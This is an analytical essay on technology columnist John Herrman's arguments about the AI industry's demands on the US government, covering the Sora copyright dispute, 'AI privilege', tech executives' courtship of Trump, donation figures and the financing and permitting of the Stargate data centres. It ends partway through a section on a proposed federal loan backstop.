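# John Herrman on the AI industry's politics and its alliance with Washington

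## What Herrman argues about AI companies and government

John Herrman writes Screen Time, a technology column at New York Magazine. He joined the magazine in August 2022, as Roush reported in *New York Magazine hires Herrman to cover tech* (2022), after covering Twitter and Amazon for the New York Times. Earlier he co-edited The Awl, ran BuzzFeed's technology section and wrote for Gizmodo and Popular Mechanics. He usually writes about the gap between what technology platforms say they are for and what they do. In a Bluesky post of May 2025, he called it "a massive favor to tech companies to talk about utility" when their real aim was still to lock people in and keep them engaged. Later that year he took the same approach to what AI companies want from government.

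Donald Trump won the US presidential election of November 2024 and took office on 20 January 2025. In July 2024, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had said they supported him because of policy toward start-ups, which they called the "little tech" agenda. Techdirt, in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), later dismissed that explanation as a cover for access and power. The investors and executives who moved to Trump and the Republicans around the election are usually called the tech right. Some of them, including Andreessen, favour accelerationism, the view that developers should build AI as fast as possible and under few legal limits.

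On 21 January, the day after the inauguration, Trump announced Stargate at the White House. Stargate is a data-centre venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. Nover put its announced size at $500 billion, all of it private money, in *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley*. Stargate is the best-known part of the AI build-out, the construction of data centres, power supply and chip capacity. The state can still back a privately funded project with money, guarantees, permits, land, legal protection or just a president's public endorsement. In a federal backstop, for example, the government promises to cover lenders' losses, so the borrower gets cheaper loans.

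Changes in the law can be worth as much to a company as a guarantee. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The state-law moratorium proposed in 2025 would have barred US states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. Fair use is the US copyright rule that allows some uses of protected work without permission. Courts decide it case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market.

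### The requests of autumn 2025

Herrman wrote a column connecting these matters around late September 2025. This account of his argument relies on the excerpts he posted on Bluesky. He began with two things OpenAI wanted at the time, concerning copyright and the privacy of chats, and questioned the assumptions behind each.

The copyright matter concerned Sora, OpenAI's tool for generating video from a written description. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the new version, Sora 2, would use copyrighted material unless the owners told OpenAI to leave it out. According to Cartoon Brew, OpenAI planned no single opt-out for all of a studio's or artist's work, so rights holders might have to register exclusions case by case. Sora would show real people only with their permission, but it would show fictional characters unless someone objected. Jackson reported in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not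 Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* (2025) that Sora 2 launched on these terms on 30 September 2025.

Herrman argues that the plan assumes the open copyright questions will be settled in OpenAI's favor. If generating a video of someone else's character is fair use, OpenAI needs nobody's permission and the opt-out is a courtesy. If it is not fair use, an owner's failure to opt out does not make it lawful, because copyright law does not treat silence as consent. The policy therefore makes sense mainly for a company that expects to win, or expects to be able to afford losing. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025), an article from a Harvard law journal, similarly infers that OpenAI probably believes fair use applies, because it did not ask permission first. The article also distinguishes two arguments OpenAI could make, that training Sora on protected works is fair use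 and that the videos Sora produces are fair use. A court might accept the first and reject the second.

These questions were still open in September 2025. The New York Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the copying of millions of articles. Thomson Reuters had won a possibly important ruling that February against Ross Intelligence, a legal AI start-up. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told the Journal that OpenAI was "certainly opening themselves up to lawsuits in particular cases", according to a summary of The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2* (2025). He had in mind the at least $1.5 billion that Anthropic, a rival AI company, had to pay to settle a case over pirated books. In September 2026 the federal government took the industry's side on training in a court statement, according to *Big AI to humanity* by Butterick (2026), a lawyer for plaintiffs in such cases.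 OpenAI did not have that support when it chose the opt-out.

The other request came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wanted conversations with chatbots to have something like legal privilege, which keeps what people tell their lawyers or doctors out of court. IBTimes UK's *'AI Chats Should Be Private'* reports that Altman suggested the phrase "AI privilege" during the Times lawsuit, after the newspaper's lawyers asked that OpenAI retain its users' data. He returned to the idea repeatedly, including in a blog post about a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* reports his reason, which is that people talk to AI about increasingly personal things, in a way they did not with earlier technology.

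Herrman observed that this privilege would also reduce OpenAI's own liability. Chat logs may be evidence that a model reproduced a newspaper's article or gave advice that ended badly, and a company is harder to sue if it cannot be made to produce them. How much harder depends on who holds the privilege. In medicine and law it generally belongs to the patient or client, who can waive it, so a user who sued OpenAI could still submit their own conversations as evidence. The privilege would mainly hinder outsiders such as the Times, who need to see many other people's conversations with ChatGPT.

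### One justification for many requests

According to Herrman, lobbyists then support requests like these by citing national security and the race with China. OpenAI had done this in March 2025, when it wrote to the White House asking for a clear copyright exemption for AI training. The company argued that China was "unlikely to respect" American or European intellectual property law and that Chinese developers probably had the same data already (quoted in Fortune, 2025). On this reasoning, copyright limits would burden American labs but not their rivals, and rights holders would gain little.

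The argument is that America will lose its lead if a rule binds Americans but not their Chinese competitors. It is strong in its way, but it isn't specific to copyright. It works equally well against state AI laws, disclosure duties or lawsuits by users, so a lobbyist who has persuaded an official of it once can reuse it. Herrman concluded that the companies "believe they might as well ask for everything".

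Others who read the industry's proposals that spring had a similar impression. Companies were sending the administration comments on a planned national AI strategy, and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* describes long wish lists of risks the companies did not want to be liable for, laws they did not want to obey and copyright problems they wanted to be rid of. Platformer also found sensible proposals on energy capacity, chip export controls and better public services. Herrman's argument is easy to overstate, because a long list of demands may include good ones.

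Herrman's argument is built around two conflicting demands from the AI industry. Companies want freedom from rules, such as state AI laws, while also asking for new legal protections that no ordinary software company has. Privilege is the clearest example. Doctors and lawyers have it as part of a bargain in which they also need a licence, owe duties to their patients and clients, and can be sued for malpractice. Altman's comparison includes only the confidentiality. A company that wanted the whole arrangement would be asking for much more regulation than it has now.

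The scale of the build-out is supposed to be the common reason for these demands. The New Republic's *AI Execs Are Demanding Government Support* reports that in the same round of comments OpenAI asked for a National Transmission Highway Act to speed up power lines, fibre connections and gas pipelines. OpenAI also wanted access to large amounts of government data, and it wanted the government to shorten the wait for data-centre power by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. OpenAI had lost $5 billion the year before, so it could not pay for its plans out of its earnings.

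In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman made his case for the scale of the project while discussing investment, not law. He agreed that the pieces cannot come one after another. The electricity, buildings, chips and customers all have to arrive at about the same time. He acknowledged the risk: "We will find out, but it is the decision we're going to make." If he is right, a delay in one piece leaves money tied up in the others, and an adverse copyright ruling or a strict state law starts to look like a threat to the whole project. That may explain how a company would come to ask for everything, but the company chose the scale itself, and the public did not promise in advance to remove obstacles to it.

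### Superintelligence as a selling point

The case for exceptional treatment is easier to make if the technology is about to become exceptional. Herrman's political argument is therefore connected to his earlier doubts about claims that human-level AI or superintelligence is imminent. He explained those doubts in a column titled *The AI-Obsessed Are Driving Themselves Mad* (2024) in print and *The AI Guys Are Driving Themselves Mad* online.

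Most of that column recounts a series of mistakes by AI enthusiasts. In August 2024 an anonymous account on X promised that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with humanlike abilities, would arrive that night. It illustrated the promise with strawberries, a reference to the rumoured internal name of an OpenAI project. Enthusiasts who might have dismissed the claim began to believe it after Altman replied to one of the account's posts. The promised dates passed without AGI arriving. The same crowd then decided that a woman calling herself Lily Ashwood, who had joined their live audio discussions and described herself as a single mother from Massachusetts, was an unreleased OpenAI model. They analysed her voice for suspicious frequencies and found the name of Ilya, an OpenAI co-founder, hidden in hers.

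Herrman was fairly gentle with the believers. He criticised OpenAI more sharply, saying that its broad claims about imminent human-level intelligence, cryptic staff posts and secrecy about products had built up anticipation "in ways that materially benefit OpenAI". Investors were growing sceptical and needed to hear the promise of much bigger models. He said it was "another matter entirely" whether OpenAI was close to technology that matched its messages.

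That reservation has held up better than a flat denial would have. The strawberry project was real, and OpenAI released it as the reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024, while the issue with Herrman's column was still on sale. Models have improved enormously since. The column, which did not predict that the technology would stall, supports the narrower point that a prediction can be sincere, and even correct, and still be useful to the company making it. Officials therefore have reason to check such predictions against something other than the company's word.

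Herrman found one such check in OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT, published in September 2025. He interpreted it using a thesis from social science that large AI models are a "cultural and social technology". On this view, a chatbot organises and passes on what people have already written and made, and is more like a library, market or bureaucracy than an artificial mind. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi have since restated the thesis in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They trace the dream of a superhuman AI to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that the dream still shapes debate.

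I suspect many readers will now think this too dismissive, but Herrman's political argument does not depend on all of it. If ChatGPT is a very popular consumer product for finding things out and getting things written, then OpenAI resembles the platforms he has always covered, and it should have to argue for legal favours on ordinary grounds. If superintelligence is close, the national-security argument is much stronger than he allows, but it no longer clearly supports exemption, because a government would have strong reasons to closely supervise a technology that could decide the balance of power between states. Companies that use the prospect of superintelligence to ask for lighter rules need some further argument.

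### Bargaining, and the case for private chats

A defender of OpenAI could answer that all this is ordinary bargaining, in which everyone opens high, so an opening demand is poor evidence of what a company expects to get. The Sora episode gives this reply some support. After days of videos that Field described in *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama* (2025) as including Nazi SpongeBobs and criminal Pikachus, Altman announced that rights holders would decide how to proceed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* reports that he promised an opt-in system three days after the launch.

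Content owners may have been bargaining too. Warner Bros. Discovery made a legal claim, insisting that "content owners do not need to 'opt out'" to prevent infringement. But legal experts told the Los Angeles Times, in a report that Slashdot excerpted, that the outcry could be a strategy to push OpenAI into paying for licences.

Whether OpenAI planned it this way is less clear. Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies* contrasts the previous year, when OpenAI courted Hollywood in meetings all over town, with the curt notice it gave studios the week before Sora 2 came out. OpenAI waited that long partly because it feared leaks. Its general counsel, Che Chang, insisted to Bloomberg that the process had been "thoughtful" and "deliberative" and that the company had consulted rights holders. Field's headline suggests a company taken by surprise. A planned opening bid and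 a misjudgement would look much the same from outside, and either fits Herrman's phrase "might as well", which describes a company that has little to lose by asking.

The retreat was also partial. OpenAI gave rights holders more control over the characters that appear in Sora's videos, but, as Gizmodo pointed out, they apparently had little say over the material used to train the model. OpenAI had conceded nothing on training, which was the subject of its request to the White House.

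The defence is better on privilege, and Herrman partly grants it. People do tell chatbots things they would tell a doctor. Altman complained on stage at one of the Times's own events that the newspaper wanted OpenAI to preserve users' logs "even if they've asked us to delete them", as PC Gamer quotes him. A user who deleted a conversation about an illness has a grievance, whatever OpenAI stands to gain. A legislature could give the privilege to users, let them waive it against OpenAI, and let courts examine anonymised logs when a third party has a serious claim. That would protect nearly everything Altman says he is worried about and remove much of the benefit to OpenAI that Herrman noticed.

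Warner Bros. could read the terms, object within days and threaten to sue. But if a government granted AI companies an exemption from copyright or state law, the exemption would bind novelists, illustrators and state legislators who had no part in the negotiation, and they could not reverse it with a week of bad publicity.

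## How AI executives and the tech right courted Trump

In a September 2025 column, Herrman described companies that "might as well ask for everything". Such companies must expect someone in Washington to listen. That month Trump gave a White House dinner for technology executives, and Herrman responded with a sarcastic remark on Bluesky. The remark did not explain why they came, but the column's suspicion is easy to extend to the dinner. Perhaps executives praised Trump and gave him money because they wanted favours, and would have done the same for whoever won. Rick Claypool, research director of the consumer group Public Citizen, has made that case at length. Public Citizen campaigns against the industry's agenda, so his descriptions deserve more caution than his figures, which come largely from campaign-finance filings.

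### Altman's reversal

In 2016 Sam Altman blogged that Trump "is irresponsible in the way dictators are" and compared him to Hitler (Claypool, 2026, *Don’t Trust Trump?*). Altman was once a registered Democrat, and he gave six-figure sums to support Joe Biden's 2020 campaign and Senate Democrats (Massoglia, 2025, *Money in Politics Roundup*). A month before the 2024 election, he gave the legal maximum of $3,300 each to two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already met Trump in June 2024 and shown him Sora (Claypool, 2026, *Big Tech Embraces Trump*).

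After Trump won, Altman gave $1 million to the inaugural fund, his largest direct political contribution. "President Trump will lead our country into the age of AI," he said that December. A week before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, another company he co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Massoglia found no other federal contribution by that company. By then Altman had also pitched Stargate to Trump.

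Altman explained himself in a post on X days after the inauguration. Watching Trump more carefully, he wrote, "has really changed my perspective on him". He regretted not having done more of his own thinking and having fallen into the "npc trap", a reference to the scripted characters in video games. He posted this during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, who was accusing OpenAI and SoftBank of lacking the money for Stargate, as Fortune (2025) reported. Musk owned a competing AI company and was close to the president, so Altman had a pressing reason to be on good terms with Trump too.

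Altman may still have sincerely changed his mind about Trump over eight years. He kept to the new position, calling the administration a "breath of fresh air" in a February interview that Fortune (2025) covered and declaring himself "politically homeless" in a July post that criticised the Democrats. But he made the gift weeks before he said he had changed his mind, and when he said it, the president had just endorsed his largest project.

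### Gifts, seats and a dinner

In the same weeks after the election, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Tim Cook of Apple, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google all visited Trump at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida home. "In this term, everybody wants to be my friend," Trump said there, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What does Big Tech hope to gain from warming up to Trump?* (2024).

Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave the inauguration $1 million, as did Cook personally. Anthropic gave $50,000. Claypool counts about $34.5 million from technology companies and executives, excluding cryptocurrency firms, out of a record total of $239 million. Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Pichai sat in front of the incoming cabinet at the ceremony, according to The Intercept (2025). Those seats had previously gone to former presidents and the new president's family, according to The New Republic's *How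 the Tech World Turned Evil*. Altman watched from an overflow room. Asked about the billionaires, Trump said, "They're not going to get anything from me."

At the dinner on 4 September 2025, Trump asked the executives one by one how much they were investing in the United States, and each answered with praise. Wired, excerpted in Political Wire's *All the President's Tech CEOs* (2025), called it an "uncanny display of fealty". Altman thanked Trump for "a very refreshing change". Google co-founder Sergey Brin was grateful that the administration was "supporting our companies instead of fighting with them".

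Zuckerberg promised to invest at least $600 billion through 2028. A microphone then picked up his apology to Trump, in which he said he "wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with". That remark is better evidence than the toasts because he did not intend it for the public. He was apparently talking about the investment figure, which would mean he had chosen a number to suit Trump.

### What the donation figures count

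Two percentages often used to show the industry's turn towards Republicans describe different groups of people. According to The New Republic, 98% of technology donations went to Democrats in 2020, and by late 2025 nearly three-quarters of the industry's political spending favoured Republicans. The 98% refers to contributions by employees of internet companies, as reported by Gulf News, which took the figure from the Center for Responsive Politics by way of CNBC. For the same election cycle, The Markup (2020) put the combined giving of technology companies, executives and employees at more than $87 million, most of it for Democrats.

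The later figure comes from Claypool (2025), in *Robo-Trump*. He added up $764.5 million from a list of thirteen very large donors, mostly executives and investors, over the 2024 elections and most of 2025. The sum includes pledges. Musk alone accounts for $351 million of it, and Jeffrey and Janine Yass, investors in TikTok's owner ByteDance, for another $116 million. Recalculating the shares from Claypool's list shows how much depends on them:

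| Donors included | Total | From Republican-leaning donors | From Democratic-leaning donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thirteen | $764.5m | 74% | 13% |
| Without Musk | $413.5m | 52% | 25% |
| Without Musk and the Yasses | $297.5m | 34% | 35% |

The remainder in each row comes from donors he classes as bipartisan.

The list also applies a single party label to each donor's entire total. All $93.6 million from Marc Andreessen counts as Republican, although he and Ben Horowitz put $70 million into cryptocurrency super PACs, and that industry supported Senate candidates from both parties. When Claypool later counted only money for Trump and Republicans, he credited the two men and their firm with $13.8 million. The labels can also understate Republican giving. The list labels Brockman bipartisan because of a $50 million pledge to a super PAC network that fights AI regulation, but he and his wife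 also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc.

A few very rich men gave the Republicans a great deal of money, and Musk gave most of it. He has kept giving, with at least $90 million in midterm donations by the end of June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Nothing in these figures suggests that the employees counted in 2020 also moved to the Republicans. The New York Review of Books similarly objected in September 2024 to headlines about a Silicon Valley realignment. Santa Clara County, which covers much of the region, had no Republican officials at any level and had given Biden more than 72% of its vote.

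### The investors' case for Trump

Unlike Altman, Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump before he won. Their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published "The Little Tech Agenda" on 5 July 2024, eight days after Biden's disastrous debate against Trump. It argued that bad government policy had become the main threat to start-ups. The document was officially non-partisan, but Broadband Breakfast's *The 'Little Tech Agenda' Becomes a Manifesto for Trump 2.0* treats it as the prelude to their endorsement of Trump.

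Later that month the two men explained their choice on their podcast. They objected to the Biden administration's legal actions against crypto companies and to its executive order on AI. They also opposed a proposed tax on the unrealised gains of the very wealthy, which they thought would ruin founders whose wealth was all in unsold shares.

These are the complaints of investors who want lower taxes and fewer rules, but accelerationism turns them into a moral cause. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, Andreessen had written that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". The manifesto formalized an existing online movement called effective accelerationism, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. Biden's order required AI companies to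 test models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Most people would consider that a modest precaution, but someone who believes the manifesto would expect the delay to cost lives.

The tech right also had a cultural grievance. Around the inauguration, Andreessen blamed Silicon Valley's shift to the right on progressive norms that had spread through American institutions since Barack Obama's second term and had hit the Valley especially hard. The Benton Institute's *Two titans explain why Silicon Valley veered right* reports that Paul Graham, another well-known investor, gave much the same explanation. Graham had urged moderates to vote for Kamala Harris, so he was not defending support for Trump of his own.

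Andreessen, who had backed Democrats for president from Bill Clinton to Hillary Clinton, gave more than $5 million to pro-Trump groups while the result was uncertain. If Harris had won, he would have faced a hostile administration, a risk that the executives who donated in December did not take. Horowitz is a less clear case, because he gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC and later the same amount to one supporting Harris. Members of the tech right also took government jobs, which the executives courting Trump mostly did not. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who hosted a $12 million fundraiser for Trump, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

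### Gain, conviction and fear

Timing is the best evidence that the executives courted Trump to get something from him. Several of them strongly condemned the storming of the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but four years later they warmly congratulated Trump. Bezos said openly that Trump seemed keen to cut regulation and that "if I can help him do that, I'm going to help him".

Altman's donations in 2025 look much the same. He gave the maximum to several Republicans who were useful to the industry, including Thom Tillis, the only senator who did not vote to strip the state-law moratorium from that year's budget bill. In March he also reportedly hosted a fundraiser for Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who has promoted investment in AI and introduced bills to regulate it. The fundraiser suggests that Altman had not converted to Trump's politics.

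But a person can court both parties and still believe what he tells each of them. Altman complained that the Biden administration was unfriendly to technology and business, and Brin showed the same resentment in his thanks at the dinner. The China argument was also older than the courtship. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* criticizes the industry's part in spreading it, but traces the American fear to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. An executive who believed in that race would have sought good relations with any president, and flattery was the way to win over Trump.

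Fear is a third motive, which the instrumental reading tends to leave out. *I Thought I Knew Silicon Valley. I Was Wrong* quotes the venture capitalist David Hornik, who says everyone in business "fears repercussions, because this administration is vindictive", and Michael Moritz, another investor, who says the executives are trying to avoid being "held up in a protection racket". It also describes the case of Tim Cook. In May 2025, about four months after donating $1 million, Cook declined to join Trump's trip to the Middle East. Trump said he had "a little problem" with him and the next day threatened a 25% tariff on iPhones.

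In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cut ties with the company and declared it a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed a deal to take its place. The dispute was over contract terms, not donations, but other executives could see what might happen to a company that refused the government.

Executives might donate to Trump and praise him out of self-interest, conviction or fear, so neither the donations nor the praise can reveal their motives. A $1 million gift is especially uninformative because companies this large would hardly notice it. Campaign filings record dates, amounts and recipients, from which it is reasonable to infer that Andreessen cared about the outcome of the election and that Altman wanted friends in both parties. The filings don't show whether Altman wanted those friends for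 OpenAI's sake or, as he would put it, for the country's, and he may not distinguish the two himself.

### The alliance under strain

By 2026 the investors' bargain looked less secure. Trump had revoked Biden's testing order on his first day back in office. But after Anthropic's model Mythos proved very good at exploiting software flaws, his administration began considering safety standards for new models, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports. Schwartz, in *Trump’s AI Agenda Collides With Reality*, attributes the administration's disorder on AI to staff turnover, turf battles and clashing views.

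Techdirt maintains that the investors wanted access all along, and they did get it. Senior White House officials call Andreessen Horowitz before anyone else outside government about moves affecting AI companies, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The New Republic. But people who sincerely wanted fewer rules would also have sought access to get them. Andreessen published his manifesto more than a year before Trump could offer him anything, which counts against the idea that he invented the cause afterwards.

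In September 2026 the leaders of the main AI labs called on Washington to regulate the industry and slow development. Democrats supported them, which irritated Doescher (2026, *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks called the alarm a political ploy by major players and suggested that the event that set it off, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, was "orchestrated". Trump sided with the sceptics. By the start of October, Aronoff (2026, *Trump Just Pledged to Let AI Companies Do Whatever They Want*) and Abramsky (2026, *Trump Is Trusting Tech Companies to Self-Police AI. What Could Go Wrong?*) were attacking him for leaving the companies to regulate themselves.

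This is hard to explain on a purely instrumental account. Executives who had supposedly paid for deregulation were asking for rules, and the president they had courted turned them down. One could argue, as Sacks does, that large companies ask for rules that hurt smaller rivals. But if asking for lighter rules and asking for stricter ones both count as proof of self-interest, no evidence could disprove the theory. To test it, one would have to specify which rules a company would resist, and then look at what its lobbyists did.

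Meanwhile the companies prepared for the Democrats to win at least one chamber of Congress in the November midterms. That spring OpenAI published a "people-first" policy paper proposing a public wealth fund and a stronger safety net. OpenAI also wrote that work on safeguards, including state regulation, "should continue", although it had lobbied the White House to override state AI laws. Aronoff, quoted by Claypool, called the paper a "convenient artifact for OpenAI to point to" if the Democrats swept the elections.

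The lobbying firm Holland & Knight warned that Democrats might investigate corporate contributions to Trump's White House ballroom, settlement money for his presidential library, and federal contracts for companies with ties to the administration. Google had agreed to pay $22 million towards the ballroom, and Meta the same amount towards the library, to settle lawsuits Trump had brought over his suspended accounts.

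## Stargate and government support for data centres

Herrman writes mainly about what AI companies ask for. Readers can check what they get in the case of Stargate, because OpenAI wanted several kinds of help with its data centres and much of the government's response is public. Trump gave the easiest kind of help, an endorsement, the day after his inauguration.

### The announcement

OpenAI had been cultivating Trump for months. In June 2024, Greg Brockman showed him Sora, accompanied by the company's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. They told Trump that such tools need enormous data centres and a lot of electricity, according to an account quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. Altman also relied on people Trump already listened to. Kang and Metz's New York Times article *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump* names Doug Burgum, the governor of North Dakota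 whom Trump later nominated as interior secretary; Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison; and SoftBank's founder Masayoshi Son.

Days before the inauguration, Altman and Trump spoke by phone for 25 minutes. Three people familiar with the call told Kang and Metz that Altman said the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He said OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centres in order to get there before China. The partners had worked on Stargate for months and timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit for it. Herrman had pointed out in 2024 that talk of imminent human-level AI helped OpenAI with investors. Altman was now using it on a president-elect and predicting the breakthrough within his term, though he may well have believed what he said.

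On 21 January, Altman, Ellison and Son joined Trump in the Roosevelt Room of the White House. Trump said Stargate would invest at least $500 billion and create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately", according to Just Security's *What Just Happened*. Ellison said ten buildings of half a million square feet each were already under construction in Abilene, Texas. Altman said AI would cure diseases "at an unprecedented rate", and told Trump, "We wouldn't be able to do this without you, Mr. President." Son promised AGI "very, very soon" and superintelligence after it. He also said that he had offered to invest $100 billion in December, that Trump had told him to go for $200 billion, and that he had now come back with $500 billion. His account suggests that the figure came from bargaining rather than from an estimate of construction costs.

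Stargate's money was private, and its first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. The investors would put in $100 billion at once and the other $400 billion over four years, Fortune (2025) reported. Sullivan (2025), in *The Oval Office ‘Stargate Project’ reveal was just more tech industry genuflecting*, noted that the project would get no government subsidies and was well under way, and called the event "mainly a performance". The name dated from at least April 2024, when The Information reported that Microsoft might spend $100 billion on an OpenAI computing cluster called Stargate (Fortune, 2025).

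Altman's thanks made little sense for Abilene, where builders had started work under Biden, but more sense for the later sites, which would need power and permits that Trump had just offered to speed up.

### Whether the partners had the money

Spending $500 billion on Stargate in four years means spending $125 billion a year. At the time, SoftBank had about $32 billion in cash and Oracle about $12 billion. OpenAI had raised roughly $18 billion in total and was losing money. Together that is $62 billion, about half of the first year's spending, even if OpenAI had spent none of what it raised. MGX could contribute more. Microsoft had around $78 billion, but it had joined Stargate only as a technology partner and had its own plan to invest $80 billion in AI that fiscal year.

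Elon Musk made the same objection more bluntly, writing that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". Altman replied, "Wrong, as you surely know," and invited him to visit the first site, according to Fortune (2025). Altman added that what was great for the country wasn't always best for Musk's companies. It was fair to question a competitor's motives, but seeing a building site in Texas would not prove that anyone had financed the remaining $400 billion.

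Musk's objection also has a weakness, because developers seldom pay for data centres entirely from cash in the bank. They put in some of their own money and borrow the rest against the buildings, the chips and the expected rent. The partners could therefore go ahead without $125 billion a year in cash, provided lenders believed that OpenAI would keep paying for computing power for many years.

The research institute Data & Society (2026) considers that belief shaky. A data centre is worth only what its tenants can reliably pay, and it is still unclear how generative AI will make enough money. Lenders accept the chips as collateral, but the chips' rental and resale values fluctuate. If demand disappoints, the collateral could lose much of its value just when the borrower stops paying. A federal backstop would relieve lenders of this risk.

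### What the companies have built

Stargate proved to be more than an announcement. In September 2025, after months of speculation that the project had stalled, the partners announced five more sites and invited reporters to Abilene. Oreskovic (2025) described a complex that was half-built but already operating. By August 2026, Abilene led a list of active data-centre construction in Texas worth $89.5 billion, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*.

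Other sites are larger but less advanced. Vantage Data Centers is building the Stargate Frontier campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's ... Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the state permitted a gas plant there with 620 engines and 2,582 megawatts of capacity. An earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. In New Mexico, a $165 billion site is under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will have computing power equal to about 5.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2028. OpenAI is also planning a $30 billion, 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia, and in August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

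These are mostly plans, leases and permits, so adding up the gigawatts would overstate what is running. OpenAI said in spring 2026 that it had reached its goal of 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure well ahead of its 2029 deadline. Siegler, in *Stargate Powers Some Gaslights*, objects that it did so by "completely changing the field". In July, ServerNews, summarising the trade publication Datacenter Knowledge in *Stargate* (2026), judged that the organisers still had to prove they could turn a $500 billion idea into working infrastructure.

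In January 2025 the partners said a single new company would invest the money. Now Oracle owns the chips in New Mexico, Vantage is building Frontier, and SB Energy will be OpenAI's landlord on the biggest campus. OpenAI is increasingly a tenant, which spares it much of the borrowing but also means that if it could not pay, the losses would spread to several other companies and their lenders.

### Permits, power and land

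At the White House, Trump promised to help "through emergency declarations" so that companies could generate electricity at their own data centres, and said he would like to open federal land to them. The administration's AI Action Plan made faster permits general policy that July. In a December New York Times article, reposted by Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2025), Cecilia Kang wrote that Trump had fast-tracked data centres and lifted many limits on chip exports. She called the relationship a "mutually beneficial alliance", but recalled that it had started badly for the companies, with tariffs, export restrictions and a continued effort to break up Meta.

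Federal endorsement may also protect Stargate from antitrust enforcement. Madhavi Singh, an antitrust researcher at Yale Law School, argues that the project threatens competition because it joins companies that ought to be rivals. She told Fortune (2025) that its "clear federal backing" made a federal investigation unlikely. Her claim would be hard to confirm even if regulators never investigated, because they might be protecting a project the president favours or might simply disagree with her about the law.

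Many of the obstacles are outside Washington's control. Texas issued the permit for Frontier's gas plant after a two-month pause in such approvals. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had said during her campaign that she would pause all data-centre permits until new guardrails were in place. The New Mexico site has faced protests and lawsuits. *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Oracle promised the state two gigawatts of renewable energy to ease the opposition, although the data centre will still run on gas. In Georgia, OpenAI is offering commitments to residents to avoid similar trouble, according to *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026).

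With local communities, Trump has mostly had to rely on persuasion. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that places without data centres would end up "backwards and poor" and urged them to "let Data Reign". Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) reports that this frustrated and confused some of his supporters, nine weeks before midterm elections in which other Republicans were avoiding the subject. Trump's endorsement in January 2025 had lost him nothing and earned him credit for other people's investment. His support in August 2026 is better evidence of commitment than that ceremony because he was risking votes for the industry.

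Earlier in 2026, however, as electricity bills rose, Trump's administration told the largest data-centre operators to cover their own costs. Energy Central's *Trump, tech giants seek to change data center narrative amid growing scrutiny* describes this as a turn away from pursuing AI dominance at all costs. It also cites a finding that 20 projects worth $98 billion had stalled or failed the previous spring as residents opposed them over noise, water and power prices.

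### The backstop of November 2025

By autumn 2025 OpenAI had about $13 billion in revenue and $1.4 trillion in spending commitments. When Brad Gerstner, one of its investors, asked how the company could meet those commitments with that revenue, Altman offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares.

A few days later, on 5 November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave a more informative answer in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. She suggested that the government could provide a backstop, a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). A guarantee that lowered the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by one percentage point would save the borrower $1 billion a year.

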